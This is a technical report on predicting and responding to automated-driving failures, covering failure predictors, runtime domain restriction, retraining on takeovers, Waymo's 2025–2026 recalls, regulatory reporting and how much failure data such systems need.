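Penalizing wrong offers three times as heavily again reduced both the remaining hazard and the availability of automated driving. With similar drives, the older detector's wrong offers fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, and the car offered to drive for only 24% of the images instead of 41%.

The version that uses all earlier drives can warn the driver sooner. It needs only the planned route, so the car could mark bad sections before leaving, while the other version has to wait for the current camera image. A compromise would be to select earlier drives whose light and weather resemble the forecast, but Gurău and colleagues did not test this.

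Neither version is ready to be used for telling a driver when to take over. In one setting, the decision changed every metre on average, or about 14 times a second at 50 km/h. The team left making the decisions more stable to future work. A practical system would have to combine the locations into sections long enough to be worth a handover, and one bad spot could then mean the driver has to drive several hundred metres that the car could have handled.

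The memory picked up causes that engineers would be unlikely to list. The neural network kept mistaking one bicycle rack for people, and the older detector did the same with a pole. Some failures linked to light also recurred at fixed places, because images become too dark where the car enters a tunnel and too bright where it leaves.

Records of places do not help on a road the fleet has never driven. A predictor based on perception errors, like the one in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, does not need such records. A carmaker could use the records on regular routes and either this kind of predictor or general rules elsewhere.

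### Narrowing the domain during the drive

Rules and maps describe what a fully working car can handle, but a car can handle less if a sensor fails or gets dirty. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the car keep a description of its operational design domain in memory and update it to match the car's current abilities. He built a proof of concept for the University of Waterloo's automated research vehicle.

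For example, a car may normally drive itself at up to 130 km/h by day or night. If its forward radar fails, the permitted domain might shrink to dry daylight at up to 60 km/h. A car in a slow, sunny traffic jam could keep driving itself, while one on an open motorway would have to slow down or hand over to the driver. If there is a dark tunnel three kilometres ahead, the car in the jam can ask the driver to take over before reaching it. Without the stored domain, the car would have to respond to the radar failure in the same way everywhere.

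Colwell's design deals with faults in the car, but the same mechanism could apply learned rules. The low-sun rule could remove the wet motorway stretch from the domain for one evening and restore it when the road dries. A smeared windscreen could make the rule stricter, so the car hands over in low sun even when the road is dry. Engineers would have to learn such combinations from data too, because a dirty camera and a low sun together may be much worse than either alone.

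### How the low-sun rule can go wrong

The table of trips records only sun and rain, but low sun often coincides with the evening rush hour. Suppose that 150 of the 200 trips in low sun on a wet road were in heavy traffic and 23 of them failed, while only one of the other 50 failed. Suppose too that 30 of the wet trips in high sun were in heavy traffic and four of them failed. The failure rate in heavy traffic on a wet road is then 15% in low sun and 13% in high sun, so the height of the sun hardly matters.

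The rule still gives useful warnings as long as commuters drive home into the sun. When the clocks go back in autumn, rush hour falls after dark, so the warnings stop but the failures continue. Engineers who trusted the rule might also spend months improving how the camera handles glare. Simulation can separate such causes by varying traffic and sun independently, provided the simulated camera reacts to both as a real one would. Nervous safety drivers can also distort the table if they take over sooner in low sun.

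A rule also cannot use a condition that nobody recorded. The lane markings may have faded on only one kilometre of the stretch, with all 24 failures there. If the data has no column for markings, the car hands over to the driver for the whole stretch on every wet evening. Missing labels cause a similar problem. Salvi and colleagues dropped about 1,250 of their 10,000 images because their condition labels were undefined, and cameras may well struggle in the same weather that is hard to classify. A place memory would find the bad kilometre without data on markings, but it would not recognise faded markings on another motorway.

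"Wet" covers everything from drizzle to a cloudburst, so the 12% may be an average of a harmless condition and a very dangerous one. Finer categories would help, but five conditions with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, which leaves about six of the 6,000 trips for each. Most combinations would have no failures, and one failure in six trips would give an estimated rate of 17%.

Finally, the road may change. If a crew repaints the markings and fixes the problem, the car will still hand control back to drivers there. Gurău's formula gives old and new observations equal weight. With 40 errors and no correct detections stored for the bicycle rack, the car would need about 60 correct detections after the rack's removal before it offered to drive there again. Engineers could reduce the weight of old records by, say, 10% a month, so that 40 errors would count as about 11 after a year. But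 records of hazards that appear only in winter would also count for less.

A car that hands control to the driver at a bad place stops collecting disengagements there, so it cannot use them to learn that the place has improved. Gurău's method avoids this problem because the detector can keep running while a person drives, and its results can be checked against the laser. Cars without a laser would need another reference for checking the detector, or a few test drives past the same place with a safety driver.

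## How fleet operators and regulators act on recorded failures

Once a fleet has recorded a failure, its operator can change the driving software, keep the cars away from the conditions in which it happened, or have the car alert a human to step in. Failure predictors are meant for the last of these, but the best-documented responses of 2025 and 2026 are new software and restrictions.

### Training the driving model on its takeovers

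The recordings that train a failure predictor can also train the driving model. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language-action model, which takes in a camera image, writes a short sentence about what to do and why, and plans a path to match.

The work took place in the CARLA simulator, where a rule-based program that has the exact position of every road user takes the place of a human driver. It takes over if the model fails for half a second to slow behind another vehicle, if a collision is less than a second away at current speeds, or if the car gets stuck because it keeps missing chances to change lanes. The program then drives for 2.5 seconds.

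Those 2.5 seconds give the model correct driving to imitate, but by then the situation is already urgent. The researchers therefore also use the second before each takeover. Nobody had corrected the car's path yet, so they train the model only on the sentence it should have written, such as an instruction to stop at once to avoid a collision instead of a milder one about slowing down. Because the model's path depends on its sentence, it should learn to brake earlier.

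In a final step, the model is trained in reconstructed takeover scenes. It generates eight responses to each scene, and training favours those that stay close to the program's path without hitting anything. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

The table shows the results after one round on 220 test routes, with each row adding one step. A route is successful if the car completes it in time and without a violation.

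| Training | Successful routes | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Takeovers added | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| More urgent sentences added | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| Second before the takeover added | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| Practice in reconstructed scenes added | 68.8% | 8.16 s |

The takeovers account for nearly all of the gain in successful routes. Including the second before each takeover hardly changed that figure but raised the average time to collision by almost half a second, so its main effect was to make the car keep more distance. The average covers all road users the car was approaching within 100 metres, and it does not show how often the car came dangerously close to one of them.

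After three rounds, the success rate was 73.7%, with about 20 more routes completed successfully than at the start. The time to collision stopped improving after the first round. Gao and colleagues suspect that the program reacts to things the model's single front camera cannot show. A human safety driver would have less of an advantage over the model, but would still have some, because people also look to the side and behind.

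The model performed best when one in five training samples came from takeovers, and worst when all of them did. Fleet operators that retrain a model on recorded failures therefore also have to include ordinary driving in the training data.

Real takeovers would be harder to use because human drivers don't record why they took over, and Wang and Zhou found that the reason is often hard to tell from a recording of the drive. The program's reason for taking over is always recorded, so the researchers can write a sentence that fits it.

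### New training data for each cause

A fleet may have only a few recordings of a particular failure. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) groups failures by cause and generates new training videos to suit each cause. The researchers, from Westlake University and the carmaker Li Auto, wanted to automate work that they say can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars per scenario.

One study began with 27 cases from recorded city driving in which a driving model had planned a path that would have ended in a collision. Experts wrote down the likely causes, and a language model extracted keywords. A clustering program sorted the keywords into three groups: foreground, background and weather.

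For each new failure, a vision-language model receives the images from six cameras with the planned path drawn on them. It assigns the failure to a group, describes the cause and turns the description into a request for data, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings. The system finds recorded scenes that match the request and copies the positions of their vehicles and road lines. A video generator then produces new footage with the same layout. Nobody has to label this footage, because the copied positions serve as labels. The driving model trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle starts again.

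After three cycles, the average collision rate of UniAD's planned paths fell from 0.31% to 0.19%, while VAD's fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%. Neither of the method's two main parts helped UniAD much on its own. Generated videos that did not target the causes left the rate at 0.31%, and targeting the causes without the video generator lowered it to 0.29%.

Ma and colleagues claim to have corrected 62.5% of the failures, but by their own count UniAD's failures fell from 22 to 14 over three cycles, a net reduction of only 36%. The 62.5% may be a mistake, because it is also the share of failures from the second cycle that remained after the third (10 out of 16).

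The first cycle also introduced one new failure, the second three and the third four. These numbers are small and come from replayed recordings, but any operator that changes its driving model runs the same risk. In 2025, a large fleet on public roads developed new failures after such a change.

### An update that sent cars past school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs Level 4 robotaxis, which have to bring themselves to a safe stop because there is no driver to take over. Waymo described a failure of these cars in a filing that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

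When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers must wait. Waymo had also designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. These two aims did not conflict in practice until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the release, the software classified some cars waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and those cars drove on.

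Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October, engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. The company installed a correction in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, then decided on 2 December to declare a recall. In the meantime, police and other authorities issued 12 citations. None of the events involved a collision.

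NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation in October after a media report of a single incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it very likely that other incidents had occurred. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district eventually documented 19 and asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's buses were loading and unloading. Waymo's recall changed only the cars' software.

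It is still unclear how well the correction worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the faulty release was on the road for about two months, while almost a year had passed since the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires somebody to have seen the car and reported it.

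### Keeping cars away from floods

Waymo responded to flooded roads by restricting where and when its cars drove. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

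The car had detected the hazard but did not stop in time, so a predictor that checked only for perception errors would have missed the failure. A permanent fix would have to correct this without making the car stop for every puddle on a fast road.

Without waiting for that correction, Waymo barred its cars on the day of the accident from places and times with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes. Four days later, it decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. The driving restrictions are the kind of narrowed operational design domain that Colwell proposed, but people at the company set them after one serious accident rather than learning them from thousands of trips.

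The restriction failed within a month. On 20 May, more than two inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and several robotaxis got stuck. A weather-based restriction can't start until there is some signal that the weather has changed, and Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The alerts were only one of the company's inputs, but evidently the others did not keep the cars off the road either.

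The condition may also have been too narrow, because the recall concerned water on faster roads, not in places like car parks. One passenger told the newspaper that her taxi got stuck in a flooded church car park and an agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed.

Waymo then suspended its service in several cities, including Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. The company said that only one of the Atlanta cars needed recovery (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026). Suspending service in a whole city is certain to prevent the failure there, but it also cancels every trip that would have gone well. In Guerin's terms, the availability cost is 100% while the suspension lasts.

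### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo tried both approaches on freeways, where its cars kept driving into roadworks. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later rows come mainly from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* ("Driverless taxis hit by two more major safety faults"), an account of the November filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

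| Date in 2026 | Failures | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases of cars passing ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
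| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed lanes | Narrowed the permitted conditions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the United States. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company was still working on the remedy.

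The condition "closed freeway lane" covers at least two kinds of failure. The Phoenix closures were planned, so the cars could have had them on their maps before setting off. In the Bay Area, the cars either did not recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. A better map would help with the first kind, while the second requires better driving software. Waymo's June remedy included both, but the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

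The restrictions also made it harder to tell whether the software had improved, because cars that stay off freeways record no new failures there. Waymo could still test the software with safety drivers or in simulation. But seven cars failed in the Bay Area on a single day in May, which suggests that one particular arrangement of cones caused all seven failures, and a test would have to include a similar arrangement.

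The other recall filed on 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a robotaxi stopped for an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of him. Once the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Restricting the cars would have been difficult here, because no map or forecast shows where an officer will step into the road.

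### Calling on a human

As of November 2026, no production car is publicly known to warn its driver using a model trained on recorded failures. Cars ask the driver to take over at the edge of their operational design domain, but engineers set those limits in advance. Kuhn's predictor remained a research project. The closest thing in everyday use may be the disengagement estimate in openpilot, an aftermarket add-on.

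False alarms and the retreat from Level 3 in Germany are two likely reasons. Carmakers also have less need of a warning once they understand a failure. If a manufacturer knows its cars handle a certain junction badly, it can exclude the junction from the operational design domain or train the driving model on it, and neither fix depends on how quickly a driver reacts. A learned warning is most useful for failures that follow a pattern nobody has yet explained.

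When a robotaxi's software is uncertain, it can request advice from a remote human assistant, who does not drive the car. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a failure of this process in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the school bus update.

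A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and both stop arms out. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The car sent the agent the right question at the right moment, and because it was standing still, the agent did not have to respond within a takeover time. The agent still answered incorrectly, and the board has not yet explained why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent had a poor view, had too little time or simply made a mistake. The recall was for a separate software fault, so even a perfect fix for that fault would not have prevented this incident.

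### What companies have to report

A robotaxi has no safety driver whose takeover would mark a recording as a failure. If it illegally passes a school bus, it may keep driving, and someone else has to notice, such as a bus driver, a police officer or the operator's monitoring staff. Rules on what companies must record and report therefore matter more for robotaxis.

California's disengagement reports are the best-known public source. Companies with a test permit have filed them once a year under the state's testing rules. The reports give the miles driven each month and, for each disengagement, the date, the type of road, who ended automated driving and a short description of the cause.

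Nobody could train a failure predictor on the disengagement reports, because they contain no camera images, no motion data and nothing from uneventful driving. Anyone can calculate miles per disengagement from them, but a company that tests on empty suburban roads will look better than one that tests in city centres. The reports cover only test vehicles, so they leave out commercial robotaxi services.

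In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports of system failures, and adding reports of hard braking and of vehicles that become stuck in traffic. These reports would depend less on how nervous the test driver was, but they would still list events without recordings.

Under a standing federal order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Crash reports alone would not have revealed the school bus problem, since none of the events in Waymo's recall filing involved a collision. Recall filings are more informative because companies explain in them what the software did and when they found out. But a company files one only after it or the agency has decided that there is a safety defect.

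In Europe, the duty to monitor cars after approval is more explicit. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant events from cars in service. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 will require continuous monitoring by manufacturers in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation 157 already requires Level 3 cars on motorways to keep an on-board log of each transition demand, emergency manoeuvre and minimal risk manoeuvre, with the time and reason.

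Such a log could supply the labels for a failure predictor but not the inputs, because the regulation does not require the car to keep camera images from the seconds before each entry. A manufacturer that wants to learn from these events has to choose to save those images before it knows which ones it will need.

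## How much failure data a warning system needs

BMW's test fleet took six months to record the 2,549 disengagements that trained Kuhn's predictor. Another carmaker might have to drive much further to record as many if its cars fail less often. It might also need more recordings than BMW did if its cars fail in more varied ways or it wants to measure the predictor's accuracy more precisely.

### Kilometres per example

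If low sun on a wet road makes a driving system fail once every 50,000 km, a fleet has to drive 1.5 million km (30 × 50,000 km) to give engineers 30 examples. Fifty test cars each driving 300 km a day would cover that distance in 100 days, while 100,000 customers each driving 40 km a day with the system on would cover it in nine hours. The table uses the same assumed fleets with different failure rates.

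| One failure every | Distance for 30 examples | 50 test cars | 100,000 customer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 150,000 km | 10 days | 54 minutes |
| 50,000 km | 1.5 million km | 100 days | 9 hours |
| 500,000 km | 15 million km | 2.7 years | 4 days |
| 5 million km | 150 million km | 27 years | 5 weeks |

Failures occur irregularly, so 1.5 million km could easily produce 20 to 41 examples. To be 95% sure of at least 30, the fleet has to drive about 2 million km.

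For a mature system, one failure per 50,000 km is closer to the rate of all failures combined than to the rate of a single cause. *DRARL* (2025), which presents a method for improving driving software using its own disengagements, cites an average of 47,000 km per disengagement in the United States. At that rate, collecting 2,549 disengagements would take about 120 million km of driving, which would take the 50 test cars 22 years and the customers' cars a month. A cause behind 1 in 100 disengagements would appear once every 4.7 million km. BMW's prototypes almost certainly failed far more often than once per 47,000 km. If a carmaker waits until its system is good enough to sell, its test fleet may no longer produce enough failures to train a predictor.

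Not every disengagement is a usable example. *DRARL* treats those without a traceable reason as not caused by the driving software. If half the recordings fail such a check, the fleet has to drive twice as far to collect the same number of usable examples.

The nine-hour estimate is based on how often customers meet low sun and wet roads on average over the year. On a dry day in July, they would record no relevant failures. A fleet of any size needs at least a year to cover every season.

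### What a test set can measure

Engineers also need failures that they keep out of training, to test the predictor on. If a predictor catches a share d of n independent test failures, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n).

Kuhn's original test set contained 255 failures. With that many failures, a detection rate of 86% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 82% and 90%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 4,600 test failures. If a tenth of the recordings were set aside for testing, as in Kuhn's thesis, the fleet would have to record about 46,000 failures in all.

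The margin of error is wider for any particular situation. If we assume that one failure in ten was a left turn, the test set had about 26 of them, and the margin for left turns would be 13 points. Repeated failures at the same junction also provide less information than independent ones. If the 255 failures came in groups of three, and the predictor always got all three right or all three wrong, they would provide only as much information as 85 independent failures, and the overall margin would grow to seven points.

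False alarms are much easier to measure, because uneventful driving is plentiful. Suppose the predictor raises no false alarm in n independent stretches of uneventful driving. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For half the alarms to be right at one failure an hour, the false positive rate must be about 0.24%. To show that a predictor meets this limit, engineers need 1,250 ten-second stretches without a false alarm, or about three and a half hours of driving. The stretches have to come from many different drives, because 1,250 in a row might all come from the same empty motorway.

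An estimate by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation (2016) also follows from the 3/n rule. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. The 50 test cars would need 81 years to drive that far.

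*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* repeats the calculation and includes the assessors' prior confidence. Assessors who are already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers need 69 million miles of driving, while those who are only 10% sure need 476 million. Evidence from before the road tests, such as proof that a simple emergency braking system works, can therefore greatly reduce the amount of test driving needed.

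The same paper advises against using disengagements instead of deaths as evidence of safety, even though disengagements are far more common. One reason is that a company judged by its disengagement rate has an incentive to improve the rate rather than safety. The researchers did find disengagements useful for planning. They had earlier fitted reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's reports to forecast how many disengagements to expect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) models disengagements in California against each company's monthly mileage, and also warns against pooling them with collisions, which are rarer and more severe.

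A test on recorded disengagements can show that a predictor anticipates disengagements, but not that its warnings prevent crashes. Testing whether they do would require comparing crash rates in cars with and without warnings. If warnings halved the crash rate, researchers would need about 70 crashes across two equal groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites one accident per 178 disengagements, and at that rate 70 crashes correspond to more than 12,000 disengagements.

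### How accuracy grows with more recordings

A learning curve shows how much a model improves with more training data. Researchers have produced a clear one for a related task, predicting collisions from dashcam video. In *BADAS* (2025), Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues trained the same model on two video collections from Nexar, the dashcam company where they work. The smaller, public collection has 1,500 videos, of which 750 show ordinary driving, 400 show collisions and 350 show near-collisions, according to *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026). The larger collection has 40,000 videos, half of which show ordinary driving.

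Average precision on Nexar's test videos rose from 0.86 to 0.91 with 27 times as much data. The researchers describe the improvement as logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point. If this trend continued, another five points would take more than a million videos.

BMW's 5,098 recordings fall between Nexar's two collections in number. If disengagements followed the same curve, eight times as many recordings would raise the average precision by only about three points. That assumption is very uncertain, because a collision depends on the road users involved, while a disengagement also depends on the driving software. Half of Nexar's test videos lead up to a collision or near-collision, so these scores are much higher than they would be in ordinary traffic.

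The model had already learned from general video before Goldshmidt and colleagues adjusted it to driving. Average precision on their validation videos was 0.93 when they adjusted the whole network, and 0.71 when they left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a simple final layer. General video therefore reduces the number of recorded failures a predictor needs, but cannot replace them.

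Performance also varied widely by type of hazard. At a fixed threshold, the model trained on the public videos did best when the other party was a car and slightly worse with lorries and buses. It missed noticeably more incidents with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and far more with animals. The researchers attribute this to the lack of such cases in the training data.

For the successor described in *Beyond the Beep* (2026), Nexar searched its recordings for rare situations and expanded the training set from 40,000 to 178,500 labeled videos. Accuracy improved most in the hardest rare categories. The amount and selection of data both changed, so this result does not show how much selection contributed. But in the motorway test by Cheng and colleagues, adding randomly chosen runs made the predictor worse, which suggests that selection matters.

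### Failures that nobody has recorded yet

From the failures they already have, engineers can estimate how likely the next one is to be the first of its kind. Irving Good and Alan Turing worked out the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is approximately

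number of kinds recorded exactly once / number of failures recorded.

This works because a failure that is the only one of its kind would be new to a collection made up of all the others. The share of such failures in the full collection is therefore an estimate of how often a further failure will be of a new kind.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 200 failures, which engineers sort into 60 kinds. Of these kinds, 34 occurred once, 11 twice and 15 more often. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is then 34/200, or 17%.

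Kinds of failure recorded only once are hardly better, since nobody can learn a pattern from one case. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that Good and Turing's result also covers kinds that have occurred a given number of times. The estimated share of future failures belonging to kinds recorded once is twice the number of kinds recorded twice, divided by the total number of recorded failures, which gives 2 × 11/200, or 11%. Together with kinds never recorded, these would make up an estimated 28% of future failures.

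This limits how many failures a predictor can catch. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a model's accuracy into parts for well-covered and poorly covered situations. The same split works for detection rates. If we assume the predictor catches 90% of familiar failures and 30% of the others, it catches 0.72 × 90% + 0.28 × 30%, or 73%, of all failures. Catching every familiar failure would raise the total to only 80%.

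The estimate depends on what engineers count as a kind of failure. "Left turn" might be one kind with 40 examples, or 40 kinds that differ in weather, traffic and road width. Pal and colleagues show the effect with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 1,533 five-second recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, and into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. With an even finer division, about 95% of the probability belonged to states with fewer than five examples. A fine enough division will push that share towards 100% for any collection of this size, so the 95% depends on the division as well as the data. For a failure predictor, two failures belong to the same kind if learning from one helps it to predict the other.

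Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that rare kinds of failure may be so numerous that together they cause most of the remaining failures, even if each is almost negligible on its own. For example, two systems could both fail once every 100,000 km, one with ten kinds of failure that each occur once per million kilometres, and the other with 10,000 kinds that each occur once per billion.

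After 10 million km, both fleets have recorded about 100 failures. The first has about ten examples of every kind, and engineers can train a predictor on them. The second has about 100 different kinds with one example each, and 99% of its future failures will be of kinds not yet recorded. It would have to drive about 700 million km to record half of the 10,000 kinds at least once. The two systems have the same failure rate, but the Good-Turing estimate is close to 0% for the first and 99% for the second.

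A real system probably lies in between, and a predictor may not need an example of every kind of failure. An unfamiliar obstacle can still make the car brake hesitantly or produce conflicting plans, and Kuhn's predictor learned to associate both with failure. It is uncertain how much this helps. When Kuhn predicted errors in image recognition, learning from past errors worked best on average, but methods that examine the recognition network's output did better on rare object classes.

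Kuhn also describes an experiment by Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy that handled unfamiliar scenes separately. A network on their small robot car recognised whether the car was in a familiar building. In new hallways, the car slowed down and recorded what it saw, and retraining then made those hallways familiar. The network detected every new hallway, but Kuhn points out that the buildings often looked drastically different, down to the colour of the floor. Roads look more alike, and the novelty is often a single object.

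### Labels go out of date

The *CorrectAD* experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests how quickly software updates make recorded failures obsolete. After the third round of retraining, ten of UniAD's 16 failures remained and four new ones appeared. As a result, 38% of the old failure labels were obsolete, and 29% of the current failures had no label. These numbers are small. The retraining also targeted these failures, so an update with another purpose might leave more labels valid.

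If every update had this effect, saving recordings for longer would soon stop helping. Assume that a carmaker updates its software every two months. Between updates, the 50 test cars drive 900,000 km and record 18 failures of a kind that occurs every 50,000 km. With 62.5% of the labels surviving each update, the number of valid examples can never exceed

18 / (1 − 0.625) = 48,

however long the fleet drives. For a failure that occurs every 500,000 km, the limit is about five, so the test fleet would never have 30 valid examples at once. The customer fleet would collect them within days of an update.

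Even after a long trend of improvement, the latest update may not make the system better, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* points out that a forecast based on the trend would not reflect the change until the next failure came surprisingly early.

The same paper estimates how much driving a new version needs if the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a fatality. If assessors are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed because the assessors' strong prior confidence applied only to the old version.

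Engineers can update outdated labels by running the new software on the old recordings and keeping the failures that recur. This requires the original sensor data, and as with Hecker's replays, the comparison becomes unreliable once the new version would have steered the car elsewhere. Engineers can also give older failures less weight, which reduces the effective number of examples, or collect failures of the new version in a simulator before its release, though the simulator may produce failures that do not happen on the road.

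The predictor may go out of date more slowly than individual labels, because raindrops on the lens are a problem for any software version. Researchers could check this by training a predictor on one version's failures and testing it on the next version's. Kuhn's six months of recordings may span several versions, but his results are averages over all of them.

### When a warning works, the failure goes unrecorded

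Early takeovers create a different problem for the labels. The hypothetical predictor gave 16 correct and 998 false warnings in 28 hours and missed four disengagements. If drivers took over after half of the warnings of each kind, they would prevent eight failures and needlessly take over in 499 uneventful stretches.

If engineers label every takeover as a failure, as Kuhn did, the new data contain 519 labeled failures, of which 499 come from false alarms. The next predictor would learn to repeat those alarms. If engineers label the early takeovers as successes because nothing went wrong, they mislabel eight dangerous scenes as safe. Discarding all takeovers that follow a warning avoids both errors but leaves only 12 failures, including the four that the predictor missed. If drivers heeded every warning, only those four would remain, and the next version would have no new examples of the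 failures that the current one predicts well.

If the predictor ran without showing warnings for 5% of the 100,000 customers, their cars would drive 200,000 km a day and record 30 low-sun failures in about a week. But if the predictor detected 80% of those failures, the carmaker would have withheld a useful warning in 24 cases. Withholding warnings is hard to defend at Level 3, where the driver may be reading, but easier to defend at Level 2 or with trained safety drivers.

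A carmaker could instead withhold one warning in 20 at random, in every car, and count each recorded outcome as 20. This exposes each driver to less risk but produces data slowly. If the predictor is right once in 63 warnings, observing 30 failures would take about 38,000 warnings.

Lu's monitoring request could preserve many labels with fewer drawbacks, because automated driving continues until the driver sees something wrong. The recording therefore shows how the system handled the scene, at least until the driver takes over. The driver has less time to act than after an early takeover, so monitoring requests suit hazards that an attentive person can deal with in a few seconds.

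Engineers can also try to work out afterwards what would have happened without the takeover. They can continue the drive in a simulator, but they have to assume how other road users would have reacted. Human reviewers can watch the recording, but they may see nothing wrong if the driver took over early. Goldshmidt and colleagues asked ten people with defensive-driving certificates to watch videos of 726 collisions and mark when they would have acted. The median mark was 1.7 seconds before impact, and 95% were less than 3.5 seconds before. If a driver takes over seven seconds before a collision would have occurred, the danger will usually not be visible yet.

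### What the car has to save and send

The car has to record continuously, overwriting old data, and save the most recent data when a failure occurs. Kuhn's recordings covered only ten seconds, which limited his warnings to seven seconds ahead, so a 30-second buffer would be more useful. The amount of storage this takes depends almost entirely on the images.

| Data | Size of ten seconds |
|---|---|
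| Kuhn's five motion variables | 2 kB |
| Planned paths of 30 points, ten times a second | 24 kB |
| One camera, compressed (8 Mbit/s assumed) | 10 MB |
| Six cameras, compressed | 60 MB |
| All sensors, uncompressed (1 GB/s assumed) | 10 GB |

In customer cars, the number of recordings is a bigger problem than the size of each one. BATON's drivers took over about once every three minutes of assisted driving. If 100,000 customers each used assisted driving for an hour a day and took over at the same rate, they would produce two million takeovers daily. Saving ten seconds of video from one camera for each takeover would require 20 terabytes a day. About 80 of those takeovers would be the low-sun failures from the first example.

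Each car could therefore send only its motion data at first, a total of about four gigabytes a day for the whole fleet, and keep the video on board for a few days. Engineers would then request the video for the takeovers that look like failures. This would save bandwidth, but the engineers would miss failures that do not show up in the motion data.

The fleet also has to save ordinary driving. If each car kept one ten-second stretch in 10,000 at random, the customers' cars would send 3,600 stretches a day, or 36 gigabytes of video from one camera. Because engineers know the sampling rate, they can work out how common a scene is in normal traffic. Random stretches will rarely come from the junction where a car failed, so engineers could also set the next cars that pass it to save their recordings.

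With each recording, the car should store:

- the software and map versions
- the place, time and weather
- the driver's steering and pedal inputs, so that engineers can exclude stretches in which the driver was already acting
- the predictor's score, and whether the car gave or withheld a warning

Each car should also record how far it drives in each condition. Thirty failures in the rain mean little without the number of kilometres driven in the rain. These totals take up only a few bytes.

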